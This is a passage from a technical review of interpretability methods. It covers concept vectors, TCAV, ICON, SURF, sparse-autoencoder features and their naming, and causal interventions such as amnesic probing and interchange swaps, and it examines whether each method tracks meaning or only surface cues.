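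Giving more weight in training to pictures with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy on icospheres from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. It requires some pictures in which the concepts appear separately, so it could not help when they always appear together.

### Forcing vectors apart

Erogullari and colleagues adjust all the concept vectors together so that they are closer to right angles. If the rows of a matrix $C$ are the vectors, scaled to length 1, their method minimises

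$$L = L_{\text{concept}} + \alpha \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when each vector matches its concept. The second is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other, because $CC^\top$ contains the cosines between them and $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

In two networks trained on faces and two trained on artificial birds, the vectors ended up almost exactly at right angles, and on average they distinguished their concepts nearly as well as before. Accuracy fell for some concepts, most of all for "young". These measurements cover only how well the concepts can be decoded.

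Erogullari and colleagues tested whether a network used a shortcut. They trained it to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added white boxes, which appeared far more often with timestamps than without them. The network came to rely on the timestamp, so it did badly when every test picture had one. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp vector from the activations slightly improved accuracy on these pictures but considerably reduced it on clean ones. Subtracting the adjusted vector instead let the network do well on both.

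The adjustment assumes that the network represents the concepts along directions at right angles. That was true in the algebra for beards and neckties, where the method could recover $u_b$ and $u_n$. If a network represents beards and moustaches along overlapping directions, forcing their vectors to right angles must misplace at least one of them. Scores along vectors at right angles can also rise and fall together across real pictures, as the "elegant" and "thin" scores for jars might. The timestamp result is therefore better evidence for the method than the angles are.

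### Steadier TCAV scores

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, address the sudden change that occurred for picture D. If a concept has no real effect on a picture's score, the estimated $S$ will be slightly above or below zero by chance. More examples bring it closer to zero but do not settle its sign, so that picture's contribution to the TCAV score remains a coin toss. Their method replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

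$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of pictures, $\tau_i$ is how much $S(x_i)$ typically varies between estimates of the vector, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A larger $\kappa$ makes the rise steeper. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the concept's true effect on that picture is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation either way. If $\tau_i$ were 0.5 for all five invented zebras, the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.70 between the two vectors, half the earlier drop.

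The usual way to make TCAV scores more stable is to split the examples into batches, compute a vector from each, and average the scores. Schnoor and colleagues instead use all the examples for one vector and choose $\kappa$ to give the same average score. In their model, this never increases the variance, and it reduces it by about a third for concepts with no effect. Tests on bird photographs supported the prediction. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit is that borderline scores are more reliable.

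This still tests whether the network uses a given direction, and smoothing does not correct the direction. In the bird photographs, some attributes were much more common in certain species, so an attribute's vector could partly represent species. Schnoor and colleagues made a second reference vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species, and the scores from the two reference vectors sometimes differed considerably. With more examples, the error relative to this second reference grew slightly for some of the smoothed methods, because they were measuring the effect of a partly wrong direction more precisely.

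### Scoring many concepts together

If a property is decodable only because it correlates with another, it should add little once the other is taken into account. Rane and colleagues built a method called ICON on this idea. It considers all the candidate concepts and the correct label at the same time, and divides the variation in a layer's activations among them. The shares add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \text{share}(c_k) + \text{unexplained} = 1$$

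When several concepts could account for the same variation, ICON attributes it to the concept most strongly linked to the activations. The unexplained share may mean that important concepts are missing from the list, or that the network represents some concepts in a way that weighted sums cannot capture.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on simulated pictures with known answers, measuring error from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON's average error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two internal layers tested, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the final output, a standard statistical method did slightly better than ICON. For the skin-lesion network trained on pictures without the microscope mark, ICON attributed less than 1% to the mark in the last two layers, however strongly the mark correlated with melanoma in the test pictures.

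Two networks trained on brain scans provided more realistic tests. One identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. The drop is good evidence for ICON's result, although the retrained network also had fewer scans to learn from.

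The other network estimated age. In the ICON analysis, actual age explained about 77% of the variation in the network's estimates, and about 22% remained unexplained. Rane and colleagues then took the five leading concepts other than age from each method and tested whether the estimates still depended on each one after accounting for age and the other concepts.

| Concept | Probe score | ICON share | Dependence detected |
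|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | 0.360 | 0.000 | No |
| Sex | 0.108 | 0.000 | No |
| Reaction time | 0.082 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Household income | 0.072 | 0.000 | No |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.072 | 0.001 | No |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.007 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Date of scan | 0.001 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Position of scanner table | 0.000 | 0.001 | No |

The probe's top concept, employment status, is easy to decode because it correlates with age. ICON ranked the three detected concepts highest, but each has a share below half a percent, so all of these effects are small. Blood pressure just missed the threshold.

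When researchers apply ICON to the output, it goes beyond testing whether a concept can be decoded, but it measures association rather than whether the network uses the concept. Rane and colleagues call it observational and recommend following it with targeted tests. Fur and the label "cat" nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs, so ICON's rule for shared variation could attribute the variation to "cat" even if the network responded only to fur. The method is better at finding a cue that is distinct from the label, such as a scanner setting, than at separating a category from its usual appearance.

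### Can the concepts reproduce the output?

Other methods find concept vectors without labels, by looking for recurring patterns in the activations, and give each vector an importance for each output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test whether such an explanation accounts for what the network does. Their measure, SURF, tries to rebuild the network's scores from the explanation alone:

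$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}$$

In this formula, $p_{i,k}$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present in the picture and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its stated importance for label $i$. SURF then compares the rebuilt scores and probabilities with the network's own across all labels. SURF uses a simple sum because people reading an explanation would have to combine the concepts in their heads.

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two earlier measures on explanations whose quality they already knew. For the best possible explanation, they used the weights of the network's own final layer. For worse ones, they randomized the importances, then the vectors too. The table shows the error in the rebuilt probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

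| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and vectors | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure ignores the importances, so it could not detect that they were random. ConceptSHAP's measure scored the completely random explanation best. It trains an extra network with about a million parameters to interpret the concepts, and that network can apparently learn much of the task itself. Control tasks expose the same weakness in flexible probes.

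Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven methods on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, with five concepts for each label. The errors ranged from 0.195 for a sparse autoencoder to 0.932 for CDISCO. ICE's explanations led to the same top label as the network for 98.9% of pictures, but they badly misrepresented the network's probabilities, with an error of 0.628.

SURF tests more than whether concepts can be decoded, because an explanation made of decodable but irrelevant concepts would fail to reproduce the scores. It does not test the effect of changing activations, and it applies only to the final layer. It also does not test whether a vector matches the name a person would give it. The network's own weights score perfectly on SURF, even though nobody could tell from the 2,048 numbers for "cat" whether the network had recognised a cat or its fur.

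## Whether learned features track meaning or form

Probes and concept vectors can only test for properties that a researcher thought of in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions in a network's activations, called *learned features*, without any labels, so someone has to name each one afterwards. The name can be wrong, because a feature active on pictures of cats may be responding only to fur. Most of this research concerns language models, where the surface cue is usually a word or phrase.

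### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ to make the following quantity small on average:

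$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with feature activity, so the autoencoder describes each input with only a few features. Some versions limit the number of active features instead.

Features are meant to be easier to understand than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they are much easier to interpret. But the training objective doesn't refer to meaning, and different sets of features can satisfy it about equally well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text. One trained on 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) preserved a language model's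 predictions nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of the features closely matched between the two.

The penalty may even favour surface cues, according to Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Suppose that passages of step-by-step reasoning share the word "wait", which adds 1 to the activations along a single direction. The rest of the reasoning has the same total size but is spread over 100 directions, because people can word the same reasoning in many ways, so each direction gets about 0.1. If the features line up with the directions, the penalty reduces each feature's activity by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if it was smaller than that. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the "wait" feature falls to 0.7, while most of the others fall to zero. On average, less than 0.3% of the squared size of the reasoning part survives,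 by a bound that Ma and colleagues prove.

This result assumes that the network spreads reasoning across many directions. If the network had a single direction for changing a plan, the autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as the one for the word. Ma and colleagues present the calculation as a simplified motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how autoencoders train.

### Names from the strongest examples

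To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. They then test whether another language model can use the name to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The research group EleutherAI estimated that naming 1.5 million features of the language model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods.

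The passages that activate a feature most strongly may share a word as well as a meaning. Suppose a feature detects only the word "wait", and 90% of the passages containing this word also describe a change of plan. If the top ten examples are typical of those passages, there is a 35% chance that all ten describe a change of plan, and a 93% chance that at least eight do. A reader could reasonably but wrongly name the feature "changing plans". Testing the name on more text from the same collection would not help much, since the word and the meaning would usually occur together there too.

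Names can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled as web development instructions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. Text written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because the feature responded to material about one programming language, Dart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found 101 features in one published collection that shared the name "plural nouns". It proposes testing whether a name can distinguish text that activates one feature from text that activates a similar one instead.

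Even an accurate description of a feature's top examples does not show which similar passages fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones, without using a name for the feature. They defined the feature's *sensitivity* as the share of new passages that activated it. Of 1,347 features that had scored well on the usual naming test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. People who did not know where the passages came from rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Poor imitations therefore do not explain most of the failures.

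Most well-named features did better than this. However, Tian and colleagues excluded almost four fifths of the features they sampled, because those features were too rare or did not respond to shortened examples. They acknowledge that these exclusions may have favoured simpler features.

Researchers name features in image networks by looking at the pictures that activate them most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this can fail when a feature does not correspond to a particular part of the picture.

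### Eyes made of text

Presenting a concept in a different format can separate its meaning from its usual wording. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar studied how the company's Claude models represent drawings made of text. Some were ASCII art, which arranges typed characters into a picture, and others were SVG code, which lists the shapes in a drawing with their sizes and positions. The researchers removed any comments that identified the drawing or its parts.

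In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature was active for the eyes in an ASCII face and an SVG face, and for descriptions of eyes in several languages. An "@" sign, a line of code for a circle and the English word "eye" have almost no characters in common, so no single word or symbol can explain the feature's activity.

A list of separate surface rules could still explain this, for example if the feature responded to "@", to small circles and to the word for "eye" in each language. The effect of context counts against a simple list. An "@" did not activate the feature by itself, but did when it followed the top two lines of a head. In SVG code, a small circle activated the feature only after a larger circle had established the face. A language model processes text in order, so its activations depend only on what came before. When the researchers moved the unchanged code for the eyes above the code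 for the rest of the face, the eyes no longer activated the feature.

The context could itself be a surface pattern, such as a small circle that follows a large one. The researchers found some support for this explanation when they tested the more advanced Sonnet 4.5 on a more complex drawing of a dog. The eye feature was also somewhat active on the ears and nose. A mouth feature was active on the mouth's curves, but when the researchers moved those curves away from the eyes, the feature became most active on the dog's red collar. These features seem to track a shape's likely role in a drawing, which takes more than recognizing a symbol but may not amount to knowing what an eye is.

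The study is also inconsistent about colour. It describes the eye feature as sensitive to the colour of the circles, but later says the features in both models were quite resilient to changes in colour and radius. Without measurements across many drawings, it is hard to know how much colour matters.

The researchers then *steered* Sonnet 4.5 by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while it wrote. They had chosen features that were active on ordinary sentences about a concept, such as a smile or a cat. They gave the model the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar drawing. Subtracting a "say smile" feature produced a frown, and subtracting less of it produced a straight mouth. Adding a "say cat" feature produced ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

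This is evidence that the link between a word and its drawn form can affect what the model writes, because a feature that only made the word "smile" more or less likely would not explain why the mouth changed shape. But the features that worked best for steering were ones that promote a particular output, not ones active when the model reads about a concept, so the steering results do not show that the model uses the eye feature to recognise faces.

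Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The study describes a few selected features and drawings, and the researchers had not yet investigated how the model computes the features from the text.

### How many features are conceptual?

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common conceptual features are by sampling 1,000 random features from each of several autoencoders. They trained all the autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open language model, with the same text. Some encoded one token at a time, while others encoded the average activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging should make any single word less important.

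For each feature, a language model read ten passages that strongly activated the feature, each from a different document. The feature counted as conceptual if one meaning or function fitted at least six passages and no surface rule could fully explain the pattern. Surface rules included rules based on exact words, fixed phrases, punctuation and names.

| Autoencoder | What it encodes | What it learns to predict | Conceptual features |
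|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | One token | The same token's activations | 17.2% |
| Temporal | One token | The same, with neighbouring tokens encouraged to share features | 16.8% |
| Mean-Chunk | Average over a passage | The same average | 34.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | Average over a passage | The same average and that of a neighbouring passage | 29.5% to 34.4% |

A fifth type, Cross-Chunk, predicts only the neighbouring passage, and the paper gives its share only in a chart. With 1,000 features sampled from each type, the sampling error is about two or three percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between BatchTopK and Mean-Chunk. The other 83% of BatchTopK's features include some for which the judge found no common rule, so they cannot all be counted as responding to surface cues.

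The thresholds favour conceptual explanations. Under the instructions, a surface rule must fit at least eight of the ten passages to explain a feature, while a meaning needs to fit only six. If seven passages contained "wait" and six described a change of plan, the feature could count as conceptual even though the word fitted more of them. A feature that responded to either of two words could also count as conceptual, since the judge had to find a single surface rule. The test could also reject features that are conceptual. A feature that represented changes of plan would fail if its ten strongest examples all happened to contain "wait". Counting names as surface rules could also exclude a feature that recognised a person from a description.

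One language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged every feature. Wang and colleagues hid the type of autoencoder from it, which should prevent bias towards any one type, but they do not report checking its decisions against people's. A person or a model may notice a shared topic more easily than a shared sentence length or frequent past-tense verbs, which could raise the overall share of features judged to track meaning. Wang and colleagues note that averaging over a passage preserves surface details as well as meaning, but it may replace an obvious cue, such as one word, with many faint ones. The higher share for Mean-Chunk may therefore come partly from surface rules that are harder to spot.

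Two papers give other reasons to be careful with such scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, found that when language models name features and score the names, the scores depend on how researchers set up the process as well as on the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an average interpretability score of 0.87 for autoencoders with partly random components, close to the 0.90 for fully trained ones.

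The meaning of "semantic" also varies between studies. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call a feature semantic if the tokens it promotes are similar, partly in spelling. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models met their criteria. One promotes words for "your" in several languages, which suggests a shared meaning. Another promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which Wang and colleagues would presumably count as a surface pattern. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

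### Trying to refute a name

A stricter test is to look for cases where a feature's name predicts wrongly. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) does this with sentences that are similar to a feature's examples but do not activate it. The name "sports" might separate football reports from recipes, but it would fail if reports about tennis left the feature inactive. The paper also revises names repeatedly and allows a name to have several components, because one feature may respond to several things. It reports that these changes improved the names.

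Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to features that earlier methods would associate with reasoning. From each autoencoder they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. For each feature, they took web text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most activated the feature. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became more active.

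That range includes small effects, and each feature's result came from whichever insertion method worked best. In the 14 combinations involving the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect (a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations). Many of the supposed reasoning features therefore responded strongly to a few words, but the highest figures overstate how many did.

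The researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. It proposed what each feature detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its previous maximum, and rewordings of reasoning passages that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to less than 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features met the researchers' definition of a reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

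This is good evidence against naming these features "reasoning", but the test is strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and could stop after three of each kind, so a feature that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly might still fail. The main experiments did not include a feature known to represent a concept, which would have shown whether any feature could pass. Inserted words may also change what the model predicts. Reasoning is more likely to follow "let me think", so a feature that represented this prediction would correctly activate. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model could represent reasoning across many features.

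Wang and colleagues tested words and meaning separately for five kinds of reasoning, including changing a plan after meeting an obstacle. For each kind, they chose one feature from each autoencoder and set the activity level that would count as a detection. They then used a language model to write two new versions of 100 passages. One version kept the reasoning but removed the telltale words, and the other kept some of those words but removed the reasoning. This resembles a cue-conflict test in which words such as "wait" are the surface cue, as elephant skin is in the image version.

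Mean-Chunk's feature detected a change of plan in 66% of the passages without telltale words, compared with under 5% for both autoencoders that encode single tokens. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the test was harder for the single-token autoencoders, because the researchers removed or kept the particular words that had activated those autoencoders' features.

They also combined the two versions into one score, averaged over the five kinds of reasoning:

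$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{reasoning detected without the words} + \text{words ignored without the reasoning})$$

A feature that was never active would score 50%, since it would miss all the reasoning but also never activate on the misleading words. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%. Temporal's score is so far below 50% that its features must often have activated on the misleading words rather than the reasoning. The three Joint-Chunk settings in the table scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, only modestly above the 50% that an inactive feature would score.

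### Associations that arise by chance

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so some will correlate with almost any label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits such errors with *knockoffs*. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that correlates with the other features as the original does, but contains no extra information about the label. A classifier then receives all the features and their knockoffs, and each feature gets the score

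$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight the classifier gives to the feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight it gives to the knockoff. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of features far below zero therefore gives an estimate of how many equally far above it are there by chance.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. This guarantee requires that the knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features, closely match the real ones. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which only roughly fits features that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations,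 but the test could also have missed features whose signal was weak or duplicated by other features.

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera controls the same kind of error while testing how removing each feature from the model affects its output. Unlike a correlation with labels, this tests whether the output depends on the feature. A feature that detects only the word "superb" could pass either test, because the word helps to identify a positive review.

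## Changing activations to see what the output depends on

An *intervention* tests whether a network's output depends on its activations at a given layer, which a probe cannot show because it only reads them. Researchers run the network up to that layer, change the activations, let the later layers finish the computation, and compare the new output with the original. If the "cat" score depends on a direction that represents fur in that layer, removing the direction should change the score. It is difficult to remove the fur information without changing anything else.

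### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical properties from BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the last layer's activations.
2. Remove the part of every activation that the probe uses. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, this replaces $a$ with $a - (w \cdot a)w$.
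3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probes do hardly better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Predict words from the altered activations and measure how much accuracy has fallen.

Any removal might do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94%.

| Erased property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before erasure (guessing) | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
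|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76% (11%) | 7% | 12% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92% (32%) | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% (59%) | 94% | 94% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase fairly well, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing the broad part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than random removal did. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret because the erasure removed almost all of the activations, and random removal did nearly as much damage.

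In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered its score by 1.5 points, while random removal lowered it by 0.4. So whether BERT uses a property can depend on the task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers might also have used phrase boundaries already.

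Erasing a concept can also remove a cue correlated with it. In the invented layer from the discussion of TCAV, one activation responds to stripes and the other to grass. The average activations were (5, 4) for striped pictures and (1, 1) for random ones, and the "stripes" vector was (0.8, 0.6). Erasing that vector moves both averages to (−0.12, 0.16), so the differences in both stripes and grass disappear. A network that used only grass would then do badly, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had used stripes.

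To check whether erasing a property had also removed other information, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct value of that property as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy rose to 97% for the broad part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role had probably removed other information too. Full recovery is weaker evidence that nothing else was removed, because the retrained step may use the extra input to compensate for other lost information.

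### Changing the concept in the picture

Another way to isolate a concept is to change it in the picture and keep everything else the same. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect as

$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the network's score for picture $I$. The notation $do(C=1)$ means that someone has put the concept into the picture, rather than selected a picture that already contains it.

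Researchers trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, so the researchers could recolour them and calculate exactly how colour affected the output. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones in the training data were red, colour still had no effect on the network's output, but TCAV gave it the highest possible score, 1.0.

Photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to draw pictures with or without a given concept. One version draws both pictures from the same random starting point, and the other redraws a real picture with the concept reversed. They tested both versions on the bars and on photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, where the exact effect was also known.

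| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Exact effect | Newly drawn pairs | Redrawn real pictures | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The newly drawn pairs gave good estimates. The redrawn pictures came close when 99% of one class and 50% of the other contained the pasted object (0.29, against an exact effect of 0.33), but they missed about half of the effect or more in the last three rows. TCAV scores are not directly comparable, because they measure how many pictures respond, not how strongly. Even so, a score of 0.76 is misleading for a colour the network ignores.

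The generative model is trained on pictures with the same correlations, so when used to add a bicycle it might add a car too. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the label itself has a large estimated effect and that a random, meaningless concept has almost none, though passing both checks does not prove that other estimates are right.

Hand-made changes can also alter more than one thing at once. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an experiment on how a language model explains an answer after seeing a hint. Changing which option the hint named also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer, so the experiment could not separate the effects of these two changes.

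### Swapping part of one run into another

The causal concept effect shows whether a concept affects the output, but not which activations represent it. To test a particular part of the activations, researchers use an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on a base picture and a source picture, copy that part of the source's activations into the base run, and compute the rest of the base run.

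Suppose that a network names both the colour and the shape of an object. The base is a red square and the source is a blue circle. The prediction depends on what the copied part carries:

| Copied part carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Shape | "red circle" |
| Colour | "blue square" |
| Both | "blue circle" |
| Neither | "red square" |

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such predictions that come true. This score needs to be compared with the score of a swap that has no effect. If there are two possible answers and the hypothesis predicts no change for half of the pairs, that baseline is 50%.

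The choice of pictures matters too. Suppose the network answers only "square" or "circle", and every square in its training pictures was red and every circle blue. With the same two pictures, copying either the shape or the colour could change the answer to "circle". A blue square would be a better source, because copying its colour would produce "circle" only if the network used colour.

Often no single neuron carries the shape by itself. Let $s$ be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose that two neurons have the activations $s+c$ and $s-c$, so a red square gives (2, 0) and a blue circle gives (−2, 0). Copying the first neuron changes both properties, and copying the second changes neither. But researchers can also copy only the part along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

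$$h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v = (2,0) + (-2,-2) = (0,-2)$$

These are the activations for a red circle, so $v$ carries shape.

### Learning which part to swap

In a real network, nobody knows the right direction in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, a method that learns the direction. It rotates the activation space, swaps a chosen number of the rotated dimensions, and compares the network's answer with the predicted one. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the error, without changing the network. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap.

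Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. They tested the hypothesis that the network first works out whether each pair matches. The best learned swap of activations was 100% accurate on the examples used to find it, while swapping whole neurons reached at most 73%. They could not split the part that recorded whether the first pair matched into a representation of the objects, so it seems to represent the relation.

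Their second test had a different result. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Swapping the part of the activations matched to "the first word implies the second" also reached 100% accuracy. But a further search within that part found separate representations of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy. BERT had stored the words there and must have compared them later. Activations can therefore get a perfect score for a concept even if they only record the surface cues that the network later uses to work it out.

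The search can also fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports searching two versions of a language model for the digit carried from one column to the next in addition. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer once in one version and eight times in the other. This is poor evidence that the models do not use a carried digit, because the search covered only four layers and might have missed it.

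### Shape and colour in vision networks

*Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a Stanford student project by Bunnapradist, applied the method to a ResNet-18. The network learned three invented categories, each with its own pair of shapes and background colour. A "blicket", for example, was a circle and a square on yellow. Each swap was meant to move one property towards another category and change the label to match. This worked for 95% of image pairs when the property was background colour, 76% when it was the colour of a shape and 68% when it was the type of shape.

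Bunnapradist concludes that the network depends most on background colour, which is plausible because the background fills most of the picture and identifies the category by itself. The order of the other two properties is uncertain because there were only 60 pairs for each, so 76% and 68% differ by about five pairs. Each shape also had a fixed colour in training, so changing the colour or shape produced a combination the network had not been trained on.

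In a more thorough study of vision transformers, *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP's image encoder to judge whether two simple objects matched in both shape and colour. In one test, the objects differed only in shape, and the researchers copied shape information from another picture to make them match. If the swap worked, the network would answer "same". In the early layers, they could change either shape or colour without disturbing the other. From the fifth layer on, swaps in the objects' patches worked no better than chance.

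They also replaced the shape or colour information of both objects with artificial values. The network could often compare the objects when these values were sums of two real ones, but it failed when they were random. Its comparison does not depend on memorising particular objects, but it works only on values fairly similar to those it has seen.

A harder task required the network to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation. A linear probe could decode whether the objects in a pair matched from about the fifth layer onwards. Adding the probe's direction to the activations reliably reversed that judgement at the fifth layer, but not in deeper layers, where the probe was still accurate. The network had probably already moved the information elsewhere by then, so the copy that the probe decoded no longer affected the output.

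Separating shape from colour also seems to help a network generalise. Lepori and colleagues trained a new network with an extra objective that encouraged this separation. Its accuracy on new combinations of shape and colour rose from 76% to 86%. The objects all had simple shapes and plain colours, so the study provides little evidence about fur or ears in photographs.

### Swaps that open an unused pathway

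A swap can produce the predicted answer by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, the second can affect the output but is zero for every input, and the third passes the input on to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the third unit unchanged. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for the source input, but only because the swap uses variation in the first unit to make the second nonzero.

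Makelov and colleagues found what they believe is a real case in the language model GPT-2, which had to complete sentences with the right name. For example, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over some milk, so Mary must be the one who receives it. They made pairs of sentences that differed in which name came first and tried to swap only that information, which should make GPT-2 choose "John" instead of "Mary". They tested one processing block and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

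| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| One learned direction in the block | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 14% | 0.2% |
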